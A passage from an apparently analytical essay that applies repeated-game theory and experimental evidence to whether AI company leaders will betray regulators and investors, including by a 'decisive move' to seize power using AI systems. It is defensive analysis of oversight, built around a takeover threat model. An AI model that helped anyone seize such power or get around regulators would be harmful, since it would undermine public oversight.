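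Other work has narrowed the disagreement. Winter (1994), in *A Necessary and Sufficient Epistemic Condition for Playing Backward Induction*, reports that each player needs to know only that the players will be rational at later moves, even if earlier moves were irrational. The induction therefore still works after a surprising move if everyone treats it as an isolated slip, though Pettit and Sugden argue that people may reasonably read more into it. *Decision-making and the backward induction argument* (1999) weakens the requirement further. Players don't have to believe that the players will be rational later, as long as they don't believe that they won't be. Halpern (2016), in *Substantive rationality and backward induction*, compares Aumann's theorem with an apparently opposite result by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Both are correct, but they interpret the phrase "if the player were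 to reach this point" differently.

Aumann's theorem is therefore sound, but it requires common knowledge, which he stresses means absolute certainty, so that even a belief held with probability 1 does not qualify. No regulator is that certain about the leader of an AI company, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that trust must collapse years in advance. Trust could still collapse late, when the end is close and only one or two steps of reasoning away. A regulator who is fairly sure of a betrayal next year does not need common knowledge to refuse a permit this year.

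### When both sides see the end coming

A leader cannot make a decisive move before the technology for it exists, but unraveling can bring forward ordinary breaches, such as hiding a failed safety test or dropping a promise to share results. Courts can still punish the leader for these. If the fine of 8 from the earlier example were certain to follow each breach in the first two years, the leader would do better by being honest in those years, and the regulator could safely grant the permits for them even though both sides expected a betrayal in the third. Reliable legal penalties can therefore confine the damage to the last round. The chain store's problem returns if punishing a breach would leave the authorities worse off than letting it go.

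Once a decisive move is technically possible, the way partners respond can affect its timing. Take the earlier example in which success is worth 100, failure costs 50 and δ is 0.9. An attempt with a chance p of success is then worth 150p − 50. Suppose the leader's chance is 0.60 this year and would be 0.62 from next year on. An attempt now is worth 40. Another honest year followed by an attempt is worth

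3 + 0.9 × 43 = 41.7,

so the leader waits. Now suppose a worried regulator adds delays and conditions that reduce the value of honest dealing from 3 to 1 a year, but do nothing to make an attempt harder. Waiting is then worth 1 + 38.7 = 39.7, which is less than 40, and the leader acts this year. The regulator's precaution has brought the betrayal forward.

The result changes if the regulator's measures also reduce the chance of success. In the last three cases below, that chance is the same every year.

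| What the regulator does | Value of an honest year | Chance of success | What pays the leader best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0.60, then 0.62 | An attempt next year |
| Cuts the reward for honesty only | 1 | 0.60, then 0.62 | An attempt now |
| Cuts the reward and hinders an attempt slightly | 1 | 0.45 | An attempt now |
| Hinders an attempt slightly and keeps the reward | 3 | 0.45 | Lasting honesty |
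| Cuts the reward and hinders an attempt severely | 1 | 0.35 | Lasting honesty |

Lasting honesty is worth 30 to the leader if the reward is 3 a year, but only 10 if it is 1 a year. With the smaller reward, an attempt becomes worthwhile at a 0.40 chance of success instead of 0.53. The same mild restriction, which leaves a 0.45 chance, therefore prevents an attempt when the reward is 3 but not when it is 1.

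Early withdrawal protects partners if they withhold something the leader still needs. If a chip supplier stops deliveries while the company is short of computing power, a decisive move by the leader is less likely to succeed. If the company already has the chips and has trained the system, stopping deliveries mainly removes a reason for the leader to wait. Timing matters for investors too, because money they have already handed over gives them much less influence than money they have only promised.

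The size of the possible loss also matters. A regulator who gains 2 from an honest year and loses 8 from a breach should grant the permit if the chance of a breach is below 0.2. If the breach would be a decisive move that makes the regulator lose 198, the chance has to be below 0.01. A cautious regulator may then be right to withdraw the permit early even from a leader who is very probably honest, as long as withdrawing it makes the decisive move harder. Inspections and limits on who can give orders to the company's AI systems can also make the move harder, while leaving an honest leader with most of the reward for good conduct.

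## Reputation when others do not know what kind of person they face

Suppose the regulator in the permit game thinks there is a 1% chance that the leader is a committed type, who would keep the safety promises even in the last year. In the early 1980s, the economists David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that a chance this small can sustain honest dealing for most of a long relationship, even when everyone knows when it will end. An opportunistic type, who keeps promises only while it is advantageous, can benefit from being mistaken for a committed type, which requires keeping promises.

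### A partner who might be facing a tit-for-tat player

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, analysed a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds. The two players can represent a leader and a partner. In each round, both get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets a, which is more than 1, and the other gets b, which is less than 0. Because a + b is less than 2, taking turns defecting is worse for them than steady cooperation.

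The partner has a prior belief, q, which is the probability that the leader is committed to tit for tat. This strategy cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did last. With probability 1−q, the leader is an opportunist. The argument goes as follows:

1. Once it is common knowledge that the leader is an opportunist, both players defect in every remaining round and get 0.
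2. If the partner has just defected, an opportunistic leader defects too. A tit-for-tat player would retaliate, so cooperating would expose the leader.
3. With n rounds left, a partner who has just cooperated can expect at least qn + b. The partner can cooperate until the leader defects, and defect from then on. This earns n against a tit-for-tat player, and at worst b against an opportunist. A partner who has just defected can expect at least q(n−1) + 2b, because returning to cooperation costs one round and one more b.
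4. An opportunistic leader can imitate tit for tat, and a player who does so finishes at most a − b behind the other. The leader can therefore expect at least q(n−1) + 3b − a.
5. If the leader defects now, the most it can bring is a, with nothing afterward. If the leader cooperates, the worst result is b now and q(n−2) + 3b − a later.

After a round in which the partner cooperated, the leader therefore cooperates for certain if

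q(n−2) + 4b − a > a, that is, if n > (2a − 4b + 2q)/q.

With a = 1.5, b = −1 and q = 0.1, the right-hand side is 7.2/0.1 = 72. While more than 72 rounds remain, an opportunistic leader acts exactly like a tit-for-tat player.

This condition applies only to the leader. The partner might still defect, but each defection provokes retaliation and leaves the partner worse off, so a rational partner can't do it often. From this, Kreps and colleagues derive a limit on the number of rounds in which either player defects. The limit depends on q and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. In the example it is 236, so both players would cooperate in at least 9,764 rounds of a 10,000-round game. If the players avoid any equilibrium when another would make both of them better off, neither defects while more than 73 rounds remain.

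Kreps and colleagues call their bounds loose. Even if the partner is certain of facing a tit-for-tat player (q = 1), the formula allows defection in any of the last ten rounds, although it should occur only in the final one. So 72 marks the earliest point at which the leader might start to defect, and the leader may start much later. A simpler game lets us calculate the starting point exactly.

### Twenty investors and one leader

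*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) adds the same kind of doubt to Selten's chain-store game, and its method also works for promises. Suppose a leader deals with 20 investors in turn, and each sees how the leader treated the earlier ones. An investor who refuses gets 0. One who invests gains 1 if the leader keeps the promise and loses 1 if the leader breaks it. As before, the leader gets 3 for keeping a promise, 10 for breaking one and nothing after a refusal, and δ is 1. A committed leader keeps every promise. The investors start with q at 0.01.

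The last investor knows that an opportunist would cheat, and so invests only if the leader is committed with probability at least 0.5.

Now suppose that two investors are left and that this chance stands at 0.25. If opportunists always cheated at this point, a kept promise would prove commitment, and the last investor would trust the leader completely. An opportunist would then do better to keep this promise and cheat the last investor, for 13 instead of 10. But if opportunists always kept this promise, the last investor would learn nothing and refuse, and an opportunist would do better to cheat now. In equilibrium the opportunist is unpredictable and keeps the promise with a probability of one third. The investor then sees a chance of

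0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.5

that the leader will keep the promise, which is just enough to invest. If the leader does keep it, the chance that the leader is committed rises to 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, which is just enough for the last investor.

The belief that an investor needs therefore halves with each additional investor still to come, and with n investors left, counting the current one, it is 0.5ⁿ. This is about 0.008 at n = 7 and 0.016 at n = 6. With eight or more investors left, the next one will invest at a belief of 0.01 without further proof, so an opportunist does better to keep the promise and wait. With seven left, the next investor needs a belief above 0.01, and the opportunist starts to cheat some of the time.

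| Investors left | Belief that the leader is committed, after a clean record | Chance that the investor trusts the leader | Chance that an opportunist keeps the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 20 | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | 1% | 100% | 64% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 70% | 49% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 70% | 48% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 70% | 47% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 70% | 43% |
| 2 | 25% | 70% | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | 70% | 0% |

From the sixth-last investor on, each investor is indifferent between investing and refusing, and invests with probability 0.7. This makes the opportunist indifferent between cheating now, which brings 10, and waiting to cheat the next investor, which brings 3 + 0.7 × 10 = 10. If one of these investors refuses, the leader has no chance to earn trust, so the later ones refuse as well.

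With 2,000 investors, the first row of the table would cover 1,993 of them and the other rows would stay the same. An opportunist cheats only in the last seven rounds, whether there are 20 investors or 2,000. With 20, an opportunist can expect 13 × 3 + 10 = 49, compared with nothing if everyone had known from the start that they faced an opportunist.

The leader has to be patient enough for this to work. If δ is below 0.7, an opportunist cheats the first investor, because 10 now is worth more than 3 now and 10 next year. Kreps and Wilson likewise found that a chain that discounts the future heavily gives way to the first competitor.

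The same reasoning changes the result of the three-permit game, in which the regulator needs a 0.8 chance of honesty before granting the last permit. To grant the first of three permits, the regulator needs to believe there is about a 0.51 chance (0.8³) that the leader is committed. With thirty permits, a chance of about 0.001 is enough to grant the first. Adding permits made no difference under strict backward induction, but here it greatly lowers the initial belief the regulator needs.

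### Where the doubt comes from

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, explain why some doubt of this kind is needed. Without it, observers have no reason to expect even a long pattern of conduct to continue into the next round. They also argue that the doubt is realistic, because a firm may have bound itself to a course of action or may be playing a larger game that outsiders can't see. Its decisions may also come from a group of people with different aims, or from someone who has not worked out the best strategy. All of these could apply to an AI company.

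The doubt can be very indirect. Kreps and colleagues analysed a version of the game in which the partner knows that the leader is an opportunist, but the leader isn't sure that the partner knows. The leader keeps up the imitation, hoping that it is working, and the partner plays along because the partner also benefits from cooperation.

Milgrom and Roberts give a numerical example with an established firm and two possible challengers. The first challenger knows that the firm would rather share its market than fight. The firm thinks there is an even chance that the second challenger doesn't know this. Fighting the first challenger lowers the firm's payoff by 0.2, but if the second challenger doesn't know the firm's preference, the fight would scare it off and raise the firm's payoff by 1. On average the firm gains 0.3 by fighting, so the first challenger stays away even though it knows the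 firm would rather share. Similarly, a company leader might keep a promise to a government that already distrusts the leader, because investors are watching and may not share the government's distrust.

Other kinds of uncertainty about a player support cooperation less reliably. Kreps and colleagues also considered players who might enjoy cooperating with someone who cooperates. If only one player might have this preference, and everyone knows that the other prefers to betray, both defect in every round. The known opportunist will defect in the last round, so the other player gains nothing by cooperating then, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. If both players might have this preference, they can cooperate until the last few rounds, but they can also defect from the beginning.

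Kreps and Wilson accept that results like theirs depend on the type of doubt the theorist chooses. They suspected that a clever choice could produce almost any outcome, and they thought game theory could not settle which choice was right. Milgrom and Roberts, however, found that their results kept the same general character when they added firms that fight until a fixed number of markets remain and then stop, as long as observers still thought the firm might be one that always fights. The models show that concern for reputation can survive a known end, but whether it does in a particular case depends on what observers believe about the people involved.

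### Regulators can benefit from doubt too

Doubt about a regulator's motives can also restore the credibility of its threats, even if carrying them out would hurt it, as fighting would hurt Selten's chain store. In one of Kreps and Wilson's examples, challengers believe there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain enjoys fighting. While more than ten challengers remain, even a chain that hates fighting would fight any that entered, so they stay out. Companies would have reason to comply if they saw a similar chance that a regulator would close an offender however much that hurt the regulator.

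Few companies would test such a regulator. In an example by Milgrom and Roberts, challengers enter only if they see at least a three-in-four chance of going unpunished. A firm that always punishes then faces at most four challenges if challengers initially see a one-in-a-thousand chance that it always punishes, nine if that chance is one in a million, and 14 if it is one in a billion. These limits hold no matter how many potential challengers there are.

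But Milgrom and Roberts also found that a reputation is worth more when its owner can use it more often and sooner. A regulator that oversees hundreds of banks will have many future chances to benefit from looking strict. A regulator that oversees a handful of AI companies, and expects only two or three more important cases before transformative AI arrives, has much less reason to accept the downsides of closing one.

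Serious conflict becomes possible when both sides have a reputation to protect. In a second model by Kreps and Wilson, the chain faces a challenger that can enter repeatedly, and neither knows whether the other is weak or strong. A weak side usually keeps fighting for another round but occasionally gives in. Both lose money while the fight lasts. A regulator that wants to look strict and a leader who wants to look defiant could end up in a similar contest.

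### A much larger loss at the end

Every investor in the example above risked the same amount. Suppose instead that the last one would lose 99 if the leader broke the promise and gain only 1 if the leader kept it. This investor needs a belief of at least 0.99. The second-last needs 0.495, the one before that needs about 0.25, and the belief needed with n investors left is 0.99 × 0.5ⁿ⁻¹.

With q at 0.01, an opportunist can now start cheating with eight investors left instead of seven, so a loss 99 times as large brings the cheating forward by only one round. Each kept promise in the final stretch doubles the belief that the leader is committed, and raising the belief the last investor needs from 0.5 to 0.99 takes less than one more doubling. Even a loss of a million couldn't bring the cheating forward by more than one round, because the required belief can't exceed 1.

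A larger prize for the leader doesn't change this date either. If the last breach earned the leader 100 instead of 10, an opportunist would still start cheating with eight investors left. The last investor would trust the leader with a probability of only 0.07, because that chance of winning 100 is enough to make waiting worthwhile.

The result is very different if every investor could lose 99. The belief needed with n investors left would then be 0.99ⁿ, and in a long game cheating could start 459 rounds before the end. In a game of 20 rounds, the first investor would need a belief of about 0.82 to invest, so an investor with a belief of 0.01 would refuse. In this model, a single catastrophic risk at the end therefore does little to weaken earlier trust, but repeated catastrophic risks can prevent trust from starting.

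### When the last partner cannot refuse

The last investor in this example is safe on average, because anyone who needs a belief of 0.99 and doesn't have it can refuse. But a decisive move may not require anyone's consent. If a leader could seize power with AI systems the company already controls, the people who stood to lose 99 could not refuse. With q at 0.01, and if opportunists always made the move, those people would lose 0.99 × 99 − 0.01 × 1 = 98 on average.

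A leader would also have less reason to behave well earlier. In the model, a leader keeps promises partly to gain the trust of the last investor, whom an opportunist then cheats. If the leader can make the last move regardless of what anyone believes, good conduct is no longer needed to get that opportunity. The earlier partners can still refuse, so an opportunist would keep ordinary promises to them until the last seven rounds with them. The leader's reputation would protect those partners in their ordinary dealings, but it would not protect anyone from the decisive move.

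Protection then depends on the last partner who can withhold something the leader still needs, such as chips or a licence for a data centre. If that partner would bear the whole loss of 99, it would have to be nearly certain that the leader was trustworthy before cooperating. But a chip supplier might lose only 1 from a betrayal while the public lost the other 98. The supplier would then cooperate if it saw a 0.5 probability that the leader was trustworthy. In the model, each partner bears all of the loss from trusting the leader, which may not be true of the companies and officials who could still stop a decisive move.

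### Why a clean record is weak evidence

Committed and opportunistic leaders both keep every promise in the first 13 rounds of the 20-round game. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, an observation changes a belief only if it is more likely under one possibility than under the other. Both types were certain to keep these promises, so the investors still see a 1 percent chance that the leader is committed, as they would after 1,993 kept promises in the longer game.

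A clean record is weak evidence that a leader is committed, but it isn't evidence that the leader is opportunistic. Observers who began by thinking the two equally likely would still think so after seeing it. In the model, one broken promise shows that a leader is opportunistic, because a committed leader would never have broken it. Kreps and Wilson suggest that this fragility is part of what makes a reputation powerful, since a person who could lose it in a single round has a strong reason to protect it.

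Real opportunists are probably less careful than the ones in the model. Suppose that one in ten of them cheats each year through impatience or bad judgment. Ten clean years would then raise observers' belief that a leader is not an opportunist from 1 percent to only about 2.8 percent. Behaving well on a single occasion when half of all opportunists would have cheated would roughly double that 1 percent, which is more than six clean years would do. Observers therefore learn most from how a leader behaved when a breach would have benefited the leader even after counting the lost future dealings, for example when the leader thought nobody would find out.

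Patient opportunists may not even need a perfect record. In *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games*, Li and Pei (2021) study a patient player who faces an endless series of partners, each of whom cares only about the present round. The player can secure nearly the same payoff as a committed type by always imitating one. Yet in some equilibria the player breaks its promises a substantial part of the time and does just as well, because partners only need promises to be reliable enough. A company and its partners can therefore do well even if its leader regularly breaks promises.

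Whether a leader keeps a promise may also depend on the size of the temptation. Suppose that only one in ten leaders who keep every ordinary promise would also refuse to make a decisive move. Even if observers were certain that a leader kept every ordinary promise, the chance that this leader would refuse the decisive move would be only 10 percent. The last investor in the example needed a 99 percent chance. A long record of keeping ordinary promises can't raise the chance above 10 percent, because leaders who would make the move have the same record as leaders who would refuse.

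### Saving credibility for a large stake

An opportunist with a good reputation also has to decide when to exploit it. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a person who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are unclear. Only actions can show that a person is reliable, so people become credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information or by performing useful services. Sobel also describes when people benefit from exploiting that credibility, which gives a hidden enemy a reason to act like a friend for a while.

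The best time to cash in depends on the stakes. Suppose that a leader will deal with a partner for four years, and that the third year matters ten times as much as each of the others. Keeping a promise brings 3 in an ordinary year and 30 in the third. Breaking one brings 10 or 100 and ends the relationship. If the partner goes on trusting the leader until the breach, the leader's total is:

- 10 for a breach in the first year
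- 3 + 10 = 13 for a breach in the second
- 3 + 3 + 100 = 106 for a breach in the third
- 3 + 3 + 30 + 10 = 46 for a breach in the fourth

An opportunistic leader would cheat in the third year, even though dealings could continue afterward. The fourth year is worth at most 10, which can't make up for the 70 the leader would lose by staying honest in the third. The third year is therefore effectively the last round, and a partner who understands this will demand as much proof of commitment as the last investor did.

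Someone waiting for a large opportunity gives up little by keeping small promises. A company might earn a regulator's trust by honestly reporting dozens of minor safety incidents. But an opportunistic leader would also report them honestly if this made the regulator more likely to believe a false report later, when the truth would stop the company's most valuable system.

### What happens when observers cannot see clearly

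The investors in the example always know whether the leader kept a promise. People who watch AI companies often see only results, which depend partly on luck. They may see a dangerous failure despite honest work, or years without an accident at a careless company.

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, studied very long relationships in which everyone sees the same imperfect signals of a player's conduct. They proved that a player can't permanently keep a reputation for conduct that would not be an equilibrium if everyone knew the player's type, so an opportunist can't pass as unconditionally honest forever.

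When results are noisy, an opportunistic leader is tempted to cheat occasionally, because one bad result no longer proves cheating. But a leader who does so will have slightly worse results on average than a committed one, and observers with a long enough record can detect the difference. As Li and Pei describe the result, partners eventually learn the player's type, and play settles into an equilibrium of the game in which that type is known from the start. The leader might still behave well in such an equilibrium if later dealings were valuable enough, but would no longer benefit from others' belief that the leader might be committed.

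The theorem does not specify how fast observers learn, which matters if transformative AI is only years away. Suppose honest work produces a good result 90 percent of the time and cheating 50 percent of the time. An opportunist who cheats in one round out of ten gets good results 86 percent of the time. Observers would need about 575 results, on average, before the odds that this leader was committed fell to a hundredth of their starting value. Few company leaders will produce that many results that outsiders can check, so an opportunist who cheats rarely could keep most of a good reputation until a decisive move became possible.

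## What people do in the last rounds of experiments

The reputation models predict when an opportunist will start to cheat, but not how many people are opportunists. Economists have studied how common opportunists are by paying people to play prisoner's dilemma matches, each with one partner and a number of rounds that both players know in advance. In most of these experiments, each person plays many matches. The last round of a match is the most informative because cooperating in it earns a player nothing later from that partner. Cooperation in that round must therefore come from something other than reputation, such as kindness, fairness or confusion.

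### How people learn to defect near the end

Selten studied known endings again in a 1986 experiment with Stoecker. Their players played 25 ten-round matches, with a new partner for each match. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) report in *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma* that play became more orderly with practice. In the first five matches, 17.8 percent followed a pattern in which both players cooperated until one defected, and then both defected for good. In the last five, 95.6 percent did.

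Once players had learned to cooperate, they started trying to defect before their partners did. On average, they intended to defect in round 9.2 of the thirteenth match and round 7.4 of the twenty-fifth. Selten and Stoecker inferred some of these intentions from written comments and could not measure the same players in every match, so the true shift may have been smaller. They left open whether cooperation would disappear with more practice or level off.

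Andreoni and Miller (1993) seemed to find the opposite in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. In one of their groups, 14 people played 20 matches of ten rounds each, and the first defection came later on average, moving from round 1.5 in the first match to round 5.5 in the last.

*Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) explained the conflict by combining data on 340 people from five earlier studies with a new experiment on undergraduates at New York University. Beginners switch between cooperating and defecting. With practice, most settle on a plan to cooperate until a chosen round, or until their partner defects, and to defect from then on. As the erratic early defections disappear, the average first defection moves later, even though the planned defections are moving earlier.

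The new experiment had up to 30 matches of four or eight rounds. People cooperated most in the eight-round version with a small temptation to defect. Even there, the round in which cooperation most often broke down, other than the first round, moved about one round earlier for every ten matches. Embrey and colleagues then used their estimates of how each person learned to simulate 1,000 matches. In this version, first-round cooperation could stay above 80 percent, although last-round cooperation fell to about 1 percent. In the other three versions, cooperation soon fell below 10 percent.

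Players in these experiments learn to defect earlier by playing the game to its end many times, whereas a regulator and the leader of an AI company would go through only one final period together. For trust between them to unravel years in advance, they would have to work out the danger of late defection by reasoning or learn it from other people's experience.

Some people keep cooperating even after long experience with the game. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017), 94 people played up to 400 ten-round matches over 20 consecutive weekdays. The first defection in a match came earlier and earlier for about a week, then stopped shifting. Around 40 percent of the players were "resilient cooperators", who avoided defecting first even at significant cost to themselves. Using a standard learning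 model, Mao and colleagues predicted that a large enough minority of such people can permanently stop cooperation from unraveling among a rational majority.

### Testing the reputation models

Andreoni and Miller tested the model of Kreps and colleagues, in which a small chance of facing a tit-for-tat player sustains cooperation. They compared four groups, whose members each made 200 choices. The first group played ordinary ten-round matches. The second had a 50 percent chance in each match of facing a computer that played tit for tat, and the third had only a 0.1 percent chance. Members of the fourth group met a new partner in every round, so they could not build a reputation.

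Cooperation was highest in the group with the 50 percent chance and lowest among the strangers, as the reputation model predicts. By the end of the session, more than 60 percent of players in every group except the strangers cooperated in the first round of a match, and fewer than 10 percent did so in the tenth. The 0.1 percent chance made no significant difference compared with ordinary matches. One likely reason is that players already expected some of the people they met to be cooperative.

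They had grounds for that expectation. Cooperation among the strangers persisted through all 200 rounds, although fewer than 30 percent of their choices were cooperative in the last ten. Andreoni and Miller concluded that the population contains a significant number of altruistic people and that the reputations players built were "well-deserved".

Embrey and colleagues measured how confident a player has to be in a partner before cooperation is worth trying. In their four-round version with a small temptation, each player got 51 points a round if both cooperated and 39 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 63 and the other got 22. Suppose the partner will either cooperate until someone defects or defect throughout:

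- Against the cooperative partner, cooperating throughout earns 4 × 51 = 204, and defecting throughout earns 63 + 3 × 39 = 180.
- Against the defector, starting with cooperation and then defecting earns 22 + 3 × 39 = 139, and defecting throughout earns 4 × 39 = 156.

Cooperation has the higher expected payoff if the chance p of a cooperative partner satisfies 24p > 17(1−p), which means p must exceed about 0.41. With the large temptation, a lone defector got 87 and the other player got 5.

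| Version | Chance of a cooperative partner needed | First-round cooperation, matches 1–15 and 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, matches 1–15 and 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small temptation, 8 rounds | 0.19 | 80%, then 88% | 9%, then 3% |
| Small temptation, 4 rounds | 0.41 | 49%, then 45% | 10%, then 4% |
| Large temptation, 8 rounds | 0.41 | 49%, then 57% | 8%, then 4% |
| Large temptation, 4 rounds | 1.00 | 29%, then 20% | 4%, then 3% |

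Many researchers had assumed that people cooperate more in longer games because they find it hard to reason back through many rounds. Embrey and colleagues chose the two middle versions to test this. One is twice as long as the other, but cooperating in either requires the same confidence in the partner, and first-round cooperation rates did not differ significantly. People responded more to what they could gain from the relationship and what they risked by trusting first than to the number of rounds they had to reason back through.

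Other results fit the reputation models less well. Cox, Jones, Pflum and Healy (2015) had two players move in turn, and showed the first mover how the second mover had played in an earlier experiment. Cooperation rose, though it should have collapsed if all players were selfish and only doubt about their motives sustained cooperation. Cox and colleagues proposed that people play tit for tat until a round they have picked in advance and then defect. On this account, people pick the round from a simple guess about the partner's plan, without considering what the partner expects of them.

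Disclosing past conduct helped trust, at least in this experiment. But the records came from games with a known last round, so they could show how someone had behaved near the end of a game. The leader of an AI company may have a long record of ordinary dealings but never have faced a comparable ending.

Kagel and McGee (2016) also found that people reason only a short way ahead. Players tried to defect one round before they expected their partners to, but did not consider that their partners might be thinking the same thing. This limited reasoning is far from the common knowledge of rationality that backward induction requires, and it helps explain why cooperation breaks down gradually instead of at the start.

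### How many people still cooperate in the final round

The table below gives last-round cooperation in matches of four or more rounds from the five earlier studies that Embrey and colleagues analyzed: Andreoni and Miller, Cooper and colleagues (1996), Dal Bó (2005), Bereby-Meyer and Roth (2006), and Friedman and Oprea (2012). Temptation is the extra gain from cheating a cooperative partner, divided by what each player gains when both cooperate instead of both defecting. A leader who can earn 3 by honoring a deal, 10 by breaching it, and nothing without one faces a temptation of 7/3, or about 2.3.

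| Study | Temptation | People | Rounds per match | Last-round cooperation in the first match | In the final match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | 0.44 | 30 | 10 | 20% | 27% |
| Friedman and Oprea | 0.67 | 30 | 8 | 30% | 23% |
| Dal Bó | 0.83 | 108 | 4 | 20% | 12% |
| Dal Bó | 1.17 | 84 | 4 | 25% | 8% |
| Friedman and Oprea | 1.33 | 30 | 8 | 37% | 3% |
| Andreoni and Miller | 1.67 | 14 | 10 | 14% | 0% |
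| Friedman and Oprea | 2.00 | 30 | 8 | 30% | 3% |
| Bereby-Meyer and Roth | 2.33 | 74 | 10 | 22% | 7% |
| Friedman and Oprea | 4.00 | 30 | 8 | 23% | 3% |

After practice, more than a fifth of players still cooperated in the last round when the temptation to defect was at its two smallest values, and almost nobody did at the largest. The comparison is rough because the samples are small and Cooper and colleagues' players played only two matches. In Embrey and colleagues' own experiment, last-round cooperation ended at 3 to 4 percent whether the temptation was 1 or 3.

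Cooperation could also decline in the last round because people expect their partners to defect, rather than because they have stopped caring about the future. Reuben and Suetens (2012) and Cabral and colleagues (2014) designed experiments to separate the two explanations. According to Embrey and colleagues, both found that people cooperated mainly for strategic reasons. This supports the premise that much everyday restraint depends on people expecting to deal with each other again.

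But these last-round figures understate how many people would cooperate with a partner who had always cooperated with them. By the last round, one player in most pairs has already defected, and even a well-meaning person may then defect in return. In *Motives Behind Cooperation in Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Chakraborty gives separate figures for players whose partners had already defected and players whose partners had not. He had 90 students at the University of British Columbia play eight matches of five rounds. Each round's payoffs were three quarters of the previous round's for some students and one quarter for the others.

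Defecting on a cooperative partner in the fifth and last round gained a student 63 Canadian cents in the slowly shrinking version and less than one cent in the other, if that match was drawn for payment. On average, 12 percent of students cooperated in the last round when 63 cents was at stake, and 23 percent did when less than a cent was at stake. By the eighth match, the rates were 5 and 25 percent. When less than a cent was at stake and both players had cooperated in the fourth round, 93 percent cooperated again in the fifth. These pairs were unusually cooperative, so the 93 percent does not describe people in general.

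Chakraborty then estimated what mix of motives best explained the students' choices.

| Type | What the person values besides money | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Nothing | 40–49% |
| Efficiency-seeking | Mutual cooperation | 36–45% |
| Altruistic | The partner's earnings | 6–20% |
| Dutiful | Cooperating, whatever the partner does | 1–4% |

The selfish students correspond to opportunistic types. Slightly more than half of the students therefore had some reason to cooperate even with no future rounds, which is not far from the 40 percent whom Mao and colleagues classified as resilient cooperators. Both figures are much higher than the last-round cooperation rates because most of these people cooperate only with partners who also do. In the quickly shrinking version, Chakraborty also measured how 47 students responded to their partners' previous moves. Fifteen rarely cooperated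 whatever their partners did, 16 usually cooperated after cooperation and rarely after defection, and only two cooperated almost unconditionally. The other 14 were hard to classify.

These estimates support the reputation models, which require only a small share of people who will not cheat, but they are less reassuring for anyone who has to trust a leader at the end. In the earlier example with 20 investors, the last investor had to put the probability of honesty at 0.5 or higher if a betrayal would lose as much as honesty would gain, and at 0.99 or higher if it would lose 99 times as much. Even if 60 percent of leaders had motives like the unselfish students', the last investor would have reason to trust a leader only in the first case.

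### How a leader's position differs from a student's

The largest difference is the size of the stakes. In Embrey and colleagues' experiment, a player gained about 4 to 16 cents by defecting on a cooperative partner in the last round. On the scale in the table, the largest temptation was 4. If a decisive move is certain to succeed and brings 100, compared with 3 for an honest year, the temptation is 97/3, or about 32.

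Chakraborty estimated that efficiency-seeking students valued mutual cooperation at about one Canadian dollar, or half the first-round gain from defecting. By that estimate, such a student would resist a last-round gain of 63 cents but defect for two dollars. His model assumes that this value stays fixed as the stakes rise, which is probably wrong when defecting would seriously harm people. Altruistic students, who were at most a fifth of the sample, differ even within the model because they care about the partner's loss, which grows with the stakes.

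A large final prize can also make early cooperation misleading. Andreoni and Samuelson (2006), in *Building rational cooperation*, studied a prisoner's dilemma played twice, varying how a fixed total stake was divided between the two periods. Their theory predicts that people cooperate more in the first period when more of the money is in the second, because they want their partner's cooperation when it will be worth most. It also predicts that once the second share is large enough, mutual cooperation in the first period becomes more likely to be followed by betrayal in the second. The experiment confirmed that starting small is best, with players earning most when the second period was worth one and a half to two times as much as the first. A decisive move would make the last period worth far more than twice the first.

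The players in these experiments also have equal power. Both can defect in the last round, so some defect because they fear their partner will. A leader whose regulators and investors can no longer respond has less to fear from them and could be more generous than the students were. That fear would return if a rival company might defect first. A leader also deals with many partners at once, and someone who cooperates only with those who cooperate could treat one partner's bad conduct as a reason to defect against all of them.

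It is harder to say whether results from students apply to company leaders. Mao and colleagues recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and also found many who kept cooperating, so the result is not limited to undergraduates. But company leaders are not a random sample of any population. The way they are selected may favour people who keep their word, people who know when to break it, or both, and none of these experiments tested leaders.

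Finally, a leader would face the ending only once. In eight of the nine rows in the table of earlier studies, last-round cooperation was higher in the first match than in the final one, so inexperience may encourage restraint. This evidence is imperfect because some of Dal Bó's and Friedman and Oprea's players had already gone through endings in other versions of the game. A leader would also have months to think and advisers to consult. When Kagel and McGee had pairs discuss each choice and play as a team, the teams defected earlier than individuals did and their cooperation unraveled faster, although some cooperation survived.

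## Known ends, uncertain ends and short AI timelines

Most of the players in those experiments knew which round would be the last. Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, so the leader of an AI company may have one more year of dealings with partners or twenty. Future dealings are worth less today if they may never happen, so the leader has less reason for restraint. But uncertainty can also protect cooperation, because backward induction starts from a known last round.

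### How a yearly chance of an end lowers the discount factor

If the interest rate is r, a certain payment of 10 next year is worth 10/(1+r) today. If there is also a chance h that the relationship ends before then, the payment arrives only with probability 1−h. The discount factor that combines the two is

δ = (1−h)/(1+r).

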